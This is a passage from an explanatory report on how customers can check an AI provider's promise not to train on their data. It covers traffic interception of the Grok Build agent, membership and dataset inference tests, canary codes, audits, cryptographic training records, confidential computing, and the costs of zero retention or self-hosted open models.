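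A company with this worry might do better to think about what it tests. Resisting flattery and admitting when the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion are valuable in an adviser, and probably add less to an agent's power than planning and carrying out a long series of actions. A public test of resisting flattery and admitting weak evidence would still help agents somewhat, but it would give developers a reason to work on qualities that users can't easily judge for themselves.

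## Can anyone check that a provider keeps its promise not to train on customer data?

Outsiders can only partly check this promise. A customer can record what its own machines send to a provider, but it can't see what the provider stores, trains on or deletes. Tests on a finished model can sometimes show that the developer trained on a particular text, but they can't show that it didn't. Better checks require the provider's cooperation or a court order.

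A promise not to train covers several steps, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Step | What a customer can check alone | What needs someone else's help |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the customer | Everything its own machines send | What an assistant's maker passes on |
| The provider stores it | Nothing | Audits, sealed hardware |
| The provider trains on it | A little, by testing the finished model | Records of the training run, disclosure in a lawsuit |
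| The provider deletes it | Nothing | Audits, regulators |

The forecasting company is better placed to check the promise than its analyst, because it can log every request it sends to the provider, while the analyst can see only what goes to the forecasting company.

### What Grok Build sent

The best-documented check of the first step is from July 2026. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), a security researcher who publishes as cereblab describes intercepting the traffic of Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding agent (Cursor took the same name later).

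Grok Build encrypts what it sends, so the researcher routed its traffic through a proxy, a program between the agent and SpaceXAI's servers, and set the computer to trust the proxy. The proxy could then decrypt and record each message before passing it on. The researcher put fake passwords and unique markers in the test projects to trace anything in the traffic back to a file.

Grok Build sent data through two channels. One carried the text the model needed to answer, and the other carried files to a Google Cloud storage bucket. In one test, the researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole project, along with its change history. From the captured upload, the researcher rebuilt a file that the agent had never opened, with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

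In a test on a 12-gigabyte project full of random data, the model's channel carried 192 kilobytes. The storage channel had carried 5.1 gigabytes when the researcher stopped recording, and the true total is higher because the upload was still running. Uploads continued even after the account had used up its free allowance and the model had stopped answering.

The researcher then switched off "Improve the model", the setting that controls training, but Grok Build still uploaded the project. SpaceXAI may have respected the setting when it chose its training data. The tests proved that the files reached the company's storage, but cereblab notes that this does not prove the company used them for training.

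The uploads stopped on 13 July, although the researcher had not updated the program. The Hacker News (2026) reports that SpaceXAI had changed a setting on its servers, and that a later version of Grok Build still contained the upload code. Because the company could have switched the uploads back on without users installing anything, a traffic test is valid only for the day someone runs it.

SpaceXAI said that it had turned off default storage for all Grok Build users from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It also published the program's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload functions, one of which now returns an error. The company released the code in a single batch with no history, so readers can't see how the program worked before the change. The code also doesn't show what happened to files already on SpaceXAI's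 servers.

Customers have no way to confirm the deletion. Axios listed this among the open questions at the time, and cereblab's update of 14 July described the deletion as not yet confirmed. Even a willing company would find deletion hard to prove, because it would have to show that no copy survives in a backup, an engineer's folder or a training set. Grok Build's new privacy command doesn't help much either, because in cereblab's test it changed how SpaceXAI retained the data but did not stop the program from sending it.

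Other coding agents did better in the same kind of test. The Hacker News reports that cereblab did not find Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex uploading whole projects. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) describes nine further runs, three each with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, in which none of the planted markers turned up. The outlet is run by software and used one prompt on one machine, so its runs are weak evidence about ordinary use. All of these agents still send the files they open, and customers can't see what happens to those files afterwards.

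### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Outsiders usually look for training with membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Most tests on language models start from the probability the model gives each word of the text. Training on a text raises those probabilities, so unusually high values are a hint that the developer trained on that text.

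But a model also gives high probabilities to text that is easy to predict. Suppose the forecasting company tests its analyst's question about Californian secession on a new model and finds that the model gives the words high probabilities. The provider may have trained the model on the question, or the training data may have included a hundred news articles about the petition.

Researchers score these tests by the chance that they rank a text from the training data above one that was not in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* tried 18 tests on the open OLMo 2 models, comparing similar texts. The best average was 0.68. On data from the later stages of training, which included WildChat conversations, the best simple test averaged 0.67. Mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. When the researchers deliberately made the two groups of texts different, scores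 moved by up to 0.42, so a test that cannot detect training data can still score well if the groups are poorly matched.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests would still not prove that a provider trained on a customer's text. To convince a judge, the customer has to show how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had not been trained on the text. Measuring that rate properly requires retraining the model without the text, which no outsider can do for a model like GPT or Claude.

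Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. One runs the test on articles published after the model's training ended, but new articles mention new events, so they would be less familiar to the model anyway. Another uses only texts from just before and just after the training cut-off. This makes the two groups more alike, but developers don't always report the cut-off date accurately, and the method can't be used for older texts.

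A third substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because the name appears throughout the rest of the web. This objection is weaker for an assistant's logs. Other people don't write about an analyst's private question, so sending it to a provider hardly changes what else the provider collects.

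The most useful reply to the critics is an experiment that meets their standard. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage of the training of a small OLMo 2 model, using the original data in the original order. They also added one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. For comparison, they used the version that the Allen Institute had already released, which was trained without the added documents.

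Even with this nearly perfect comparison, a single document was hard to detect. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out of training, the test detected only 3.8% of those included. If a customer ran such a test on 1,000 texts, 100 of which the provider had trained on, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine. More refined versions detected as much as 31.4%, but they also relied on the matching model, which no customer has. Tests that used only the finished model did little better than guessing.

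Repetition makes text much easier to detect. When the researchers inserted the same paper several times, the test began to catch most of these papers somewhere between four and eight copies. After later fine-tuning and RL, 89% of the average effect remained. Because a product sends its standing instructions with every request, they should be much easier to detect than any single question from an analyst.

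Someone can also cause a false alarm deliberately. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that a person who plants suitable text in the training data can make a test wrongly flag a document that the developer never used. A customer could try this to support a baseless lawsuit.

### The canary test

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One is the model reproducing a long, distinctive passage of the customer's text, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Another is a canary, a marker string like those in benchmarks, except that the customer chooses it at random and keeps it secret.

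Suppose the forecasting company pairs a list of 32 metals and colours with a list of 32 birds, which gives 1,024 possible codes, such as "copper heron". It draws one code at random, leaves the list and the chosen code with a lawyer, and adds the line "Internal reference: copper heron." to some of its API requests. When the provider releases a new model, the company measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,024 codes after the words "Internal reference", and ranks them.

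If the model never trained on the code, the company's draw had no influence on the ranking. The chance that the drawn code comes first is then 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. The model may well prefer "golden eagle" for reasons of its own, but this does not spoil the test, because the company would have had to draw "golden eagle" to be misled by it. In general, with $N$ codes, the chance of a false alarm from counting any rank up to $k$ as a positive result is at most

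$$\frac{k}{N}$$

Researchers often convert the rank into a score called exposure, $\log_2(N/\text{rank})$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. First place among 1,024 codes gives 10, and 32nd place gives 5. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses this score with 20,000 candidates, so the maximum is about 14.3.

The company can combine several weaker results. Suppose it plants five codes, each drawn independently from its own list, and all five end up in the top quarter of their lists. The chance of this without training is $(1/4)^5$, again 1 in 1,024. The company has to choose the rule for counting results before it runs the test. If it tests 20 separate codes and treats a first place for any of them as evidence of training, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 2%.

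A positive result would show that the code reached the training data, but not how it got there. An analyst might have pasted the prompt into a personal account with training switched on, or clicked thumbs-down, which sent the provider the whole conversation. The company should therefore use a different code for each route.

A negative result proves very little. If the provider trains on a random 1% of its traffic, a code that appears in 20 requests has an 82% chance of being missed. The provider's filters might delete the line as meaningless or as a possible identifier. The provider might also save the data for a later model. Or it might keep only the analyst's question and have a stronger model write a new answer, as the Olmo 3 team did with questions from OpenScholar. The code would then never enter the training set.

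The company can check whether its test works by sending a different code through a consumer account with training switched on, where the provider openly reserves the right to train. If the new model doesn't recognise that code either, its failure to recognise the API code is no evidence that the provider kept its promise. If it does recognise the consumer code, a negative result for the API is somewhat more reassuring, although the provider may process the two kinds of data differently.

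The ranking also requires the model's probabilities for text that the customer chooses, and many commercial APIs don't supply them. Without those probabilities, the company can only ask the model to complete the line and see whether it writes "copper heron". The chance of a correct answer by luck is still at most 1 in 1,024, but a model has to memorize a code much more strongly to write it out than to rank it first.

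### Reinforcement learning leaves different traces

The tests described so far suit training in which a model learns to imitate text. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, so it may never learn to reproduce the customer's words. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 known mathematics problems into 640 training prompts. RL changed the model, but tests based on probabilities could barely distinguish the problems it had practised from those it had not.

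Other tests look at behaviour instead. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a model with its version from before RL to find prompts on which it has both improved and changed how it answers. The signal is weaker when the model could already do the task, and a developer can hide some of the signal by altering the model's answers before users see them. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for prompts on which the model's repeated attempts have become unusually alike. This method needs only the model's answers.

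The standard tests are worst at detecting RL training, which matters for forecasting assistants because resolved questions are well suited to RL. Few customers could use the first of the newer methods, because it needs the model from before RL, which providers seldom release.

### Testing a whole collection

A customer usually cares more about whether the provider trained on its logs at all than about any single question in them. Dataset inference tests for this by combining weak evidence from many texts. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, with the matching model as a reference, 13 pairs of documents were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the version from just before the training stage.

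The pairs are essential because training on some documents also makes a model more familiar with similar ones. In the same experiment, training on related papers increased the model's familiarity with papers the researchers had left out by more than inclusion increased its familiarity with the inserted ones. If a company only compared the new model's responses to its questions with an older model's, it could mistake a general improvement in forecasting for evidence that the provider had trained on its logs.

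Most people who suspect a provider of training on their data did not set aside matching texts in advance for comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating those texts with a language model and then correcting for the differences between real and generated text. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses another weakness, false accusations, by limiting their share among the texts that a test flags.

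Some methods work without access to probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes one, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection. A provider that trains on only a sample of its traffic would use far less than that. The method in *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much its answers change. This works on some models available only through an API, if the provider sells fine-tuning. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, and the test would also require giving the provider some of the data the customer is worried about.

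The forecasting company has an advantage over an author whose books are already on the web, because it can prepare before it sends anything. It could write 200 pairs of similar questions, flip a coin to choose which question in each pair to send through the API, and keep the other private. When a new model came out, the company could test whether the model showed more signs of having been trained on the questions it had sent than on the ones it had kept. This meets the main requirement set by Zhang and colleagues, because chance alone decided which questions the provider received. Without a closely matching reference model, though, even 200 pairs might not be enough to detect training.

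### What an audit covers

Providers often answer customers' doubts with a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the provider's controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, usually by checking samples. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that each lost access to customer data.

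A SOC 2 report is useful evidence about data storage and access, but much weaker evidence about training. The provider describes its own system and decides which services the report covers. Security is the only compulsory category, so the audit may leave out confidentiality and privacy. The standard criteria do not require the auditor to trace the files in a training run back to their origin, and the auditor does not test the finished model. A provider could receive a clean report even if one of its teams had copied API logs into a training set through a system outside the audit.

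Customers can ask a provider to list "API traffic does not enter training data" as one of its controls and have its SOC 2 auditor test it by tracing samples from the training set back to their sources. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report should check that its system description includes the training systems before relying on it as evidence that the provider keeps this promise.

### Cryptographic records of training

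In a more ambitious approach, the developer could produce a record of the training run that an inspector can check against the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over its data, code and copies of the model saved during training. The inspector relies on the model briefly memorizing the data it was just trained on. If the developer used a batch of data at the stage it says, memorization of that batch should jump in the next saved copy and then fade.

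To stop the developer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards, the method computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from all the data and uses it to set the order in which the model trains on that data. Changing a single document would change the whole order, and the saved copies of the model would no longer match it. These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

The method is good at catching a developer that lists data it never used, but worse at catching one that leaves out data it did use, which is what concerns customers. The inspector can't test the model's memory of documents nobody has mentioned. Retraining a suspicious stretch would expose the unlisted data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection. A small company's logs could easily be small enough to go unnoticed. The method also doesn't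 apply to RL, where nobody knows the data in advance.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, go further towards closing the gap. Their software fingerprints the model and the data at every update and replays a random sample of the updates to confirm that the listed data produces the recorded change. Suppose it replays 1% of them, and a provider hides a customer's logs in 100 updates. The chance that a replay hits at least one is

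$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If a provider spreads customer logs across 500 training updates, the chance of catching it is over 99%, so spreading the logs thinly makes it more likely to be caught. An inspector can also check whether a particular text was in the data without seeing the rest. The system slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

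That model is tiny by commercial standards, and the inspector needs at least the finished weights. A customer with only API access to a model cannot tell whether it is the one in the record. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less, since they let a developer prove that it trained on a specified dataset without showing the dataset to anyone. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that regulators could check such proofs. The proofs are still very slow, however. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes up to a second per update on a model with only 10 million parameters.

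A more basic weakness of hashes is that changing a few words of a text produces a completely different hash. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a record built on hashes therefore can't recognise the same content in slightly different wording. A provider could have a model rewrite the analyst's question and train on the new version, and the record would correctly show that the original was absent. No record of training data would show that a provider had studied its traffic to decide which tasks to buy.

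### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to prevent a provider from training on customers' prompts by making it unable to read them. It processes the prompts inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see into. Nvidia's H100 chip already has the main parts needed for this, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, the chip starts only with approved software, and it can send a signed statement of what it is running.

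The forecasting company's server would request such a statement from the provider's machine before sending anything. It would compare the statement with the published fingerprint of a program that returns an answer to the prompt and keeps no copy. If the two matched, the server would encrypt the analyst's question so that only that program could decrypt it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the same exchange for a patient who sends medical records to a system that trains on them. In that case, the statement would be a promise that the system will use the records to train one particular model and then delete them.

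Someone still has to read the program and confirm that it keeps no copy. The guarantee also depends on the hardware. *OVIG* (2026) warns that secrets can leak through side channels, such as the timing of operations, and that AI software running in sealed hardware has been vulnerable to such attacks. Here the customer wants protection from the machine's owner, who has physical access and is harder to keep out than another customer on the same cloud.

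None of the three largest American providers appears to run its main API on sealed machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google rents out such machines but does not use them for Gemini's API, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents anything comparable. Providers have a reason to hesitate, because they want to search traffic for misuse and sealing would make that harder. A sealed program could do some of the searching, but customers would have to trust its rules for what to report.

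### Contracts, regulators and courts

Because customers can verify little themselves, their protection depends largely on what a provider would lose if someone exposed a broken promise. A business customer can sue for breach of contract, but it has to give the court some reason to believe that the provider trained on its data before it can demand the provider's records.

A lawsuit can still settle the question quickly. In January 2025, a LinkedIn Premium customer sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages to train AI models. LinkedIn denied this and showed the customer's lawyers evidence that it had not used the messages, and the customer dropped the case within days. The lawyers learned more from this evidence than they could have from any test on a finished model, but the public had to rely on the lawyers' account.

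Courts can also open training data to inspection. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on machines OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results. The search was slow and expensive even for a large newspaper, and a small forecasting company could hardly afford one like it.

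The same case shows that a court can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

Regulators can demand documents without first winning an argument about evidence, and in the United States they have sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International,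 formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

In January 2024, the commission warned companies that sell access to AI models that it could treat a broken promise about customer data as an unfair or deceptive practice, and that the remedy could include deleting the models. Everalbum lost a feature of a photo app, but deleting a leading general model would be a drastic step because it would cut off every business that depends on it, most of which would have done nothing wrong. A regulator would more likely settle for a fine, outside audits and a ban on using the data again. Even so, a provider that secretly trained on API traffic would risk losing its most valuable product for data that improved models by a few points in the published experiments.

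A provider that broke this promise would also find it hard to keep that secret. Dozens of engineers work on a large training run, and any of them could tell a journalist or a regulator where the data came from. Cursor's internal investigation, for example, reached the press.

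## What can the maker of an assistant do to limit spillover, and when is it worth the cost?

The forecasting company can cheaply keep most of its data out of general models by paying for API access, leaving data sharing off, and keeping outcomes and corrections on its own machines. Running a leading open-weight model itself would protect the data better but could cost about $760,000 a year, compared with about $5,000 for the API. No measure stops a developer from hiring experts to recreate the same kind of work.

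In the table, a route is closed if the developer never receives the data or has promised not to use it. The tasks column covers only the company's own tests, since developers can always write similar ones.

| Measure | Conversations | Feedback | Tasks and graders | Findings about use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid key, sharing off | Closed | Closed if the company sends no ratings | Closed | Partly closed | No free tokens |
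| Zero data retention | Closed | Closed if the company sends no ratings | Closed | Mostly closed | Fewer features, no batch discount |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | Closed | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed | 10% more for regional processing |
| Open-weight model on own servers | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | $24,000 to $760,000 a year |
| Outcomes and corrections kept back | Open | Closed | Partly closed | Open | A less responsive assistant |
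| Clauses that bind a buyer | Closed after a sale | Closed after a sale | Closed after a sale | Partly closed | A lower sale price |

### Zero data retention

With a paid key, a company that keeps sharing off gives up at most the free tokens, worth $2,628 a year on GPT-5.6 Sol. But one person with the right permissions can switch sharing on later. Zero data retention removes this risk, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets accounts that have it join their sharing programmes. It also means the provider has no store of old prompts that it could train on if its policy changed.

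With zero retention, the company mainly loses features. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes batch processing, stored files, code execution and managed agents from zero retention. Batch processing halves the price of each token. If half of the company's calls to Claude Opus 5.5 could wait for a batch, giving up the discount would cost it $657 a year. The company would also need special permission to use Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available model in early December. OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero retention and excludes a similar list of features.

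Features excluded from zero retention still work, so an engineer can easily use one by mistake. If an engineer uploads the file of old questions and outcomes through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic stores it until someone deletes it or it expires. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

OpenAI's milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' text out of the logs OpenAI uses to detect misuse. Customers can still use every feature, but some features store data. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% more on recent models to process data in a chosen region. That may satisfy a privacy law, but it closes none of the four routes, because it changes only where the provider handles the data.

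### Claude through Amazon

If an assistant runs on an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't receive users' questions, so it can't study them for ideas about what to train next. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* never to share customers' data with model providers or train foundation models on it. The assistant's maker still has to trust Amazon, which develops its own general models.

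An administrator can also lock the whole organisation to zero retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock then rejects requests to any model that requires storage. To use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Bedrock, the organisation would have to let AWS keep its text for up to 30 days and possibly have staff read it.

Protection would cost our company little. In October 2025, Anthropic listed a 10% premium for keeping requests within a region on Bedrock and none for global routing. At Anthropic's own rates for Opus 5.5, the premium would be about $263 a year for us. But we have to choose the right product, because Anthropic itself handles the data in "Claude Platform on AWS", a different service from Bedrock. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

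### An open-weight model on the company's own servers

If the company runs the model itself, no provider sees the questions, the answers or how many there are. The best open models are now only modestly worse than the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A proprietary model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

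Open models may lag further behind on the company's own questions. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests, and an analyst's questions are more like a private test.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of software for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for the previous Kimi model. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably needs a similar setup. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. The table compares the cost of handling the company's 365 million tokens a year, four-fifths of them input.

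| Model and where it runs | Price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, developer's API | $2 / $10 per million tokens | $1,314 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's API | $4 / $20 per million tokens | $2,628 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's API | $8 / $40 per million tokens | $5,256 |
| A smaller model on one rented H100 | $2.74 an hour | $24,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s | $64 an hour | $561,000 |
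| Kimi K3 on eight rented B300s | $86.80 an hour | $760,000 |

The Kimi API price is from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The cheapest option doesn't limit spillover by itself, because the questions go to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, whose terms determine what happens to them. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, reported the price for 32 H100s after running Kimi K3 on them in July. The price for a single H100 is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

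The company would use very little of this capacity. The eight B300s would match Fable 5.2 on cost only if the company sent about 53 billion tokens a year, 145 times its present traffic, and the chips could handle that much. It could instead collect each day's questions and rent the chips for an hour each night, which would cost about $32,000 a year. Analysts would then get their forecasts the next morning. Hyperstack's set-up took eleven minutes to start.

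A smaller model may be the most practical choice for a company with a narrow task. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one H100, to forecast slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. The forecasting company could try the same with its own resolved questions. It would have to keep the trained model private, since publishing the weights would let every agent developer benefit from its users' data.

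### Keeping outcomes and corrections back

The outcomes stay with the company unless it sends them to the provider, which is easy to do by accident. If an engineer improves the assistant's forecasts by adding twenty old questions and their results to the prompt, the provider receives those results with every request. The company can get part of the same benefit by correcting forecasts on its own machines. For example, if events that the assistant rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time, a short program can lower those forecasts before the analyst sees them.

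Corrections are harder to keep from the model. If an analyst changes 6% to 3% in a form, the new figure can stay on the company's server, but if the analyst types "6% is too high, because the petition has too few signatures", the assistant has to send that sentence to the model to respond. The company could offer a separate box for notes that aren't sent to the model, but analysts who want to argue with the forecast would find the assistant less useful.

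Withholding outcomes also works only when the outcomes are private. Anyone can look up whether California held a vote, but the news may never report whether a client's supplier missed a delivery. Without that answer, a provider could not use the question to score forecasts.

### Binding a future buyer

These measures all concern the provider, but the assistant's maker holds the most complete record, and whoever buys the company gets that record. A useful clause would forbid training general models on logs collected under the current terms, even if the logs change hands, and would let users enforce the ban. It should cover licences and joint projects as well as sales, because Cursor's data went into Grok 4.5 before SpaceX owned Cursor.

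Such promises can survive a sale. In 2000, the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Deletion is still stronger protection than a promise, so the assistant's maker could keep its resolved questions for testing and delete the raw conversations after a year or two, leaving a buyer less to train on.

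This clause lowers the price the owners get when they sell, because a model developer would offer less for logs it couldn't train on. How much less is unknown, since nobody has published a price for an assistant's logs separately from the business.

### What developers can still copy

A model developer can read an assistant maker's published methods, sign up for the product, and see what people will pay for. If banks start buying merger forecasts, developers will learn this from press releases and job adverts, even if they never see the banks' questions. They can then pay experts to write similar cases.

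A company that avoids the large providers still contributes to this effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article, predicts that the success of open models in repetitive business tasks will bring more investment in specialised ones. A forecasting company that runs its own model adds a little to the demand behind that investment.

### How much does one company's data matter?

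SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. The company's 365 million tokens are about 0.04% of one trillion, so by token count they hardly matter. But its 200 calls a day are also 73,000 forecasting questions a year, which would be a much larger share of the data used in the later stages of training.

| Compared with | The company's yearly data | Share |
|---|---|---|
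| One trillion tokens | 365 million tokens | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples | 73,000 questions | 3.5% |
| The 52,183 questions that Chandak and colleagues used to train a forecaster | 73,000 questions | 140% |

Many of the 73,000 would be duplicates or would never resolve, so the last two figures are upper limits. Most of the 73,000 would also have public substitutes in prediction markets and the news.

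The valuable part of the usage data is what a developer can't get elsewhere. Suppose analysts correct one forecast in ten, and a fifth of those corrections depend on something the model could not have found. That makes 1,460 corrections a year. In the DRIFT experiments, a warm-up on 491 well-chosen conversations produced most of the gain on one test of chat quality. Having experts write 1,460 cases would cost between $292,000 and $2.9 million at the usual $200 to $2,000 per task. The corrections would need a lot of work, though, before they were as useful as finished tasks.

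Even that sum is small for a developer that might spend $100 million a month on tasks. Withholding the corrections would therefore barely delay a determined developer, unless the corrections come with private records of outcomes. Experts can write a realistic case about a struggling supplier in ten hours, but they can't quickly produce records of a thousand real suppliers that show which ones failed.

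### The case for withholding and the case for sharing

The argument for withholding data starts with the worry that better forecasts also make agents more capable. Anyone who shares the pause campaigner Holly Elmore's doubts about benchmarks would have at least as much reason to object to giving developers the logs. People who agree with Elicit's chief executive that understanding should grow faster than the power to act would think that a company that improves agents by accident has partly worked against its own goal.

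One small company's ordinary traffic probably makes no measurable difference, but a thousand such companies that all reasoned this way would supply 365 billion tokens and 73 million questions a year. The Interconnects newsletter article also suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open models in one area, possibly by using RL directly on user feedback. If that happens, the combined decisions of many product makers will matter more, and running an open model will mean a greater loss of quality.

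The providers make the most direct case for sharing. OpenAI says API customers who share data can help its models develop to suit their needs. Anthropic tells organisations that shared sessions improve Claude's coding for all users. Both companies gain from the data, so their advice isn't neutral. Forethought, which doesn't sell models, also recommends collecting data for training judgement. If millions of people already ask general models for advice, improving those models' calibration could do more good than building a better forecasting assistant for a few hundred users.

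These positions conflict less when each type of data is considered separately. Ratings are the worst data to share, because training on them rewards persuasion. Resolved questions, paired with the evidence available at the time, are the best because their outcomes can be used to reward accuracy. The experiments with resolved questions found little that would help agents directly, but they didn't test long autonomous tasks. They justify cautious sharing but don't guarantee that it is harmless.

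The existing data-sharing programmes are poorly suited to sharing only the beneficial data, because they collect ordinary traffic or coding sessions. A forecasting company that wants general models to learn better judgement would do better to leave data sharing off, ask its users for permission, and publish a cleaned set of resolved questions without the ratings. Every developer could then train on the set, including those building agents, so a company that thinks stronger agents are the greater danger should keep it private.
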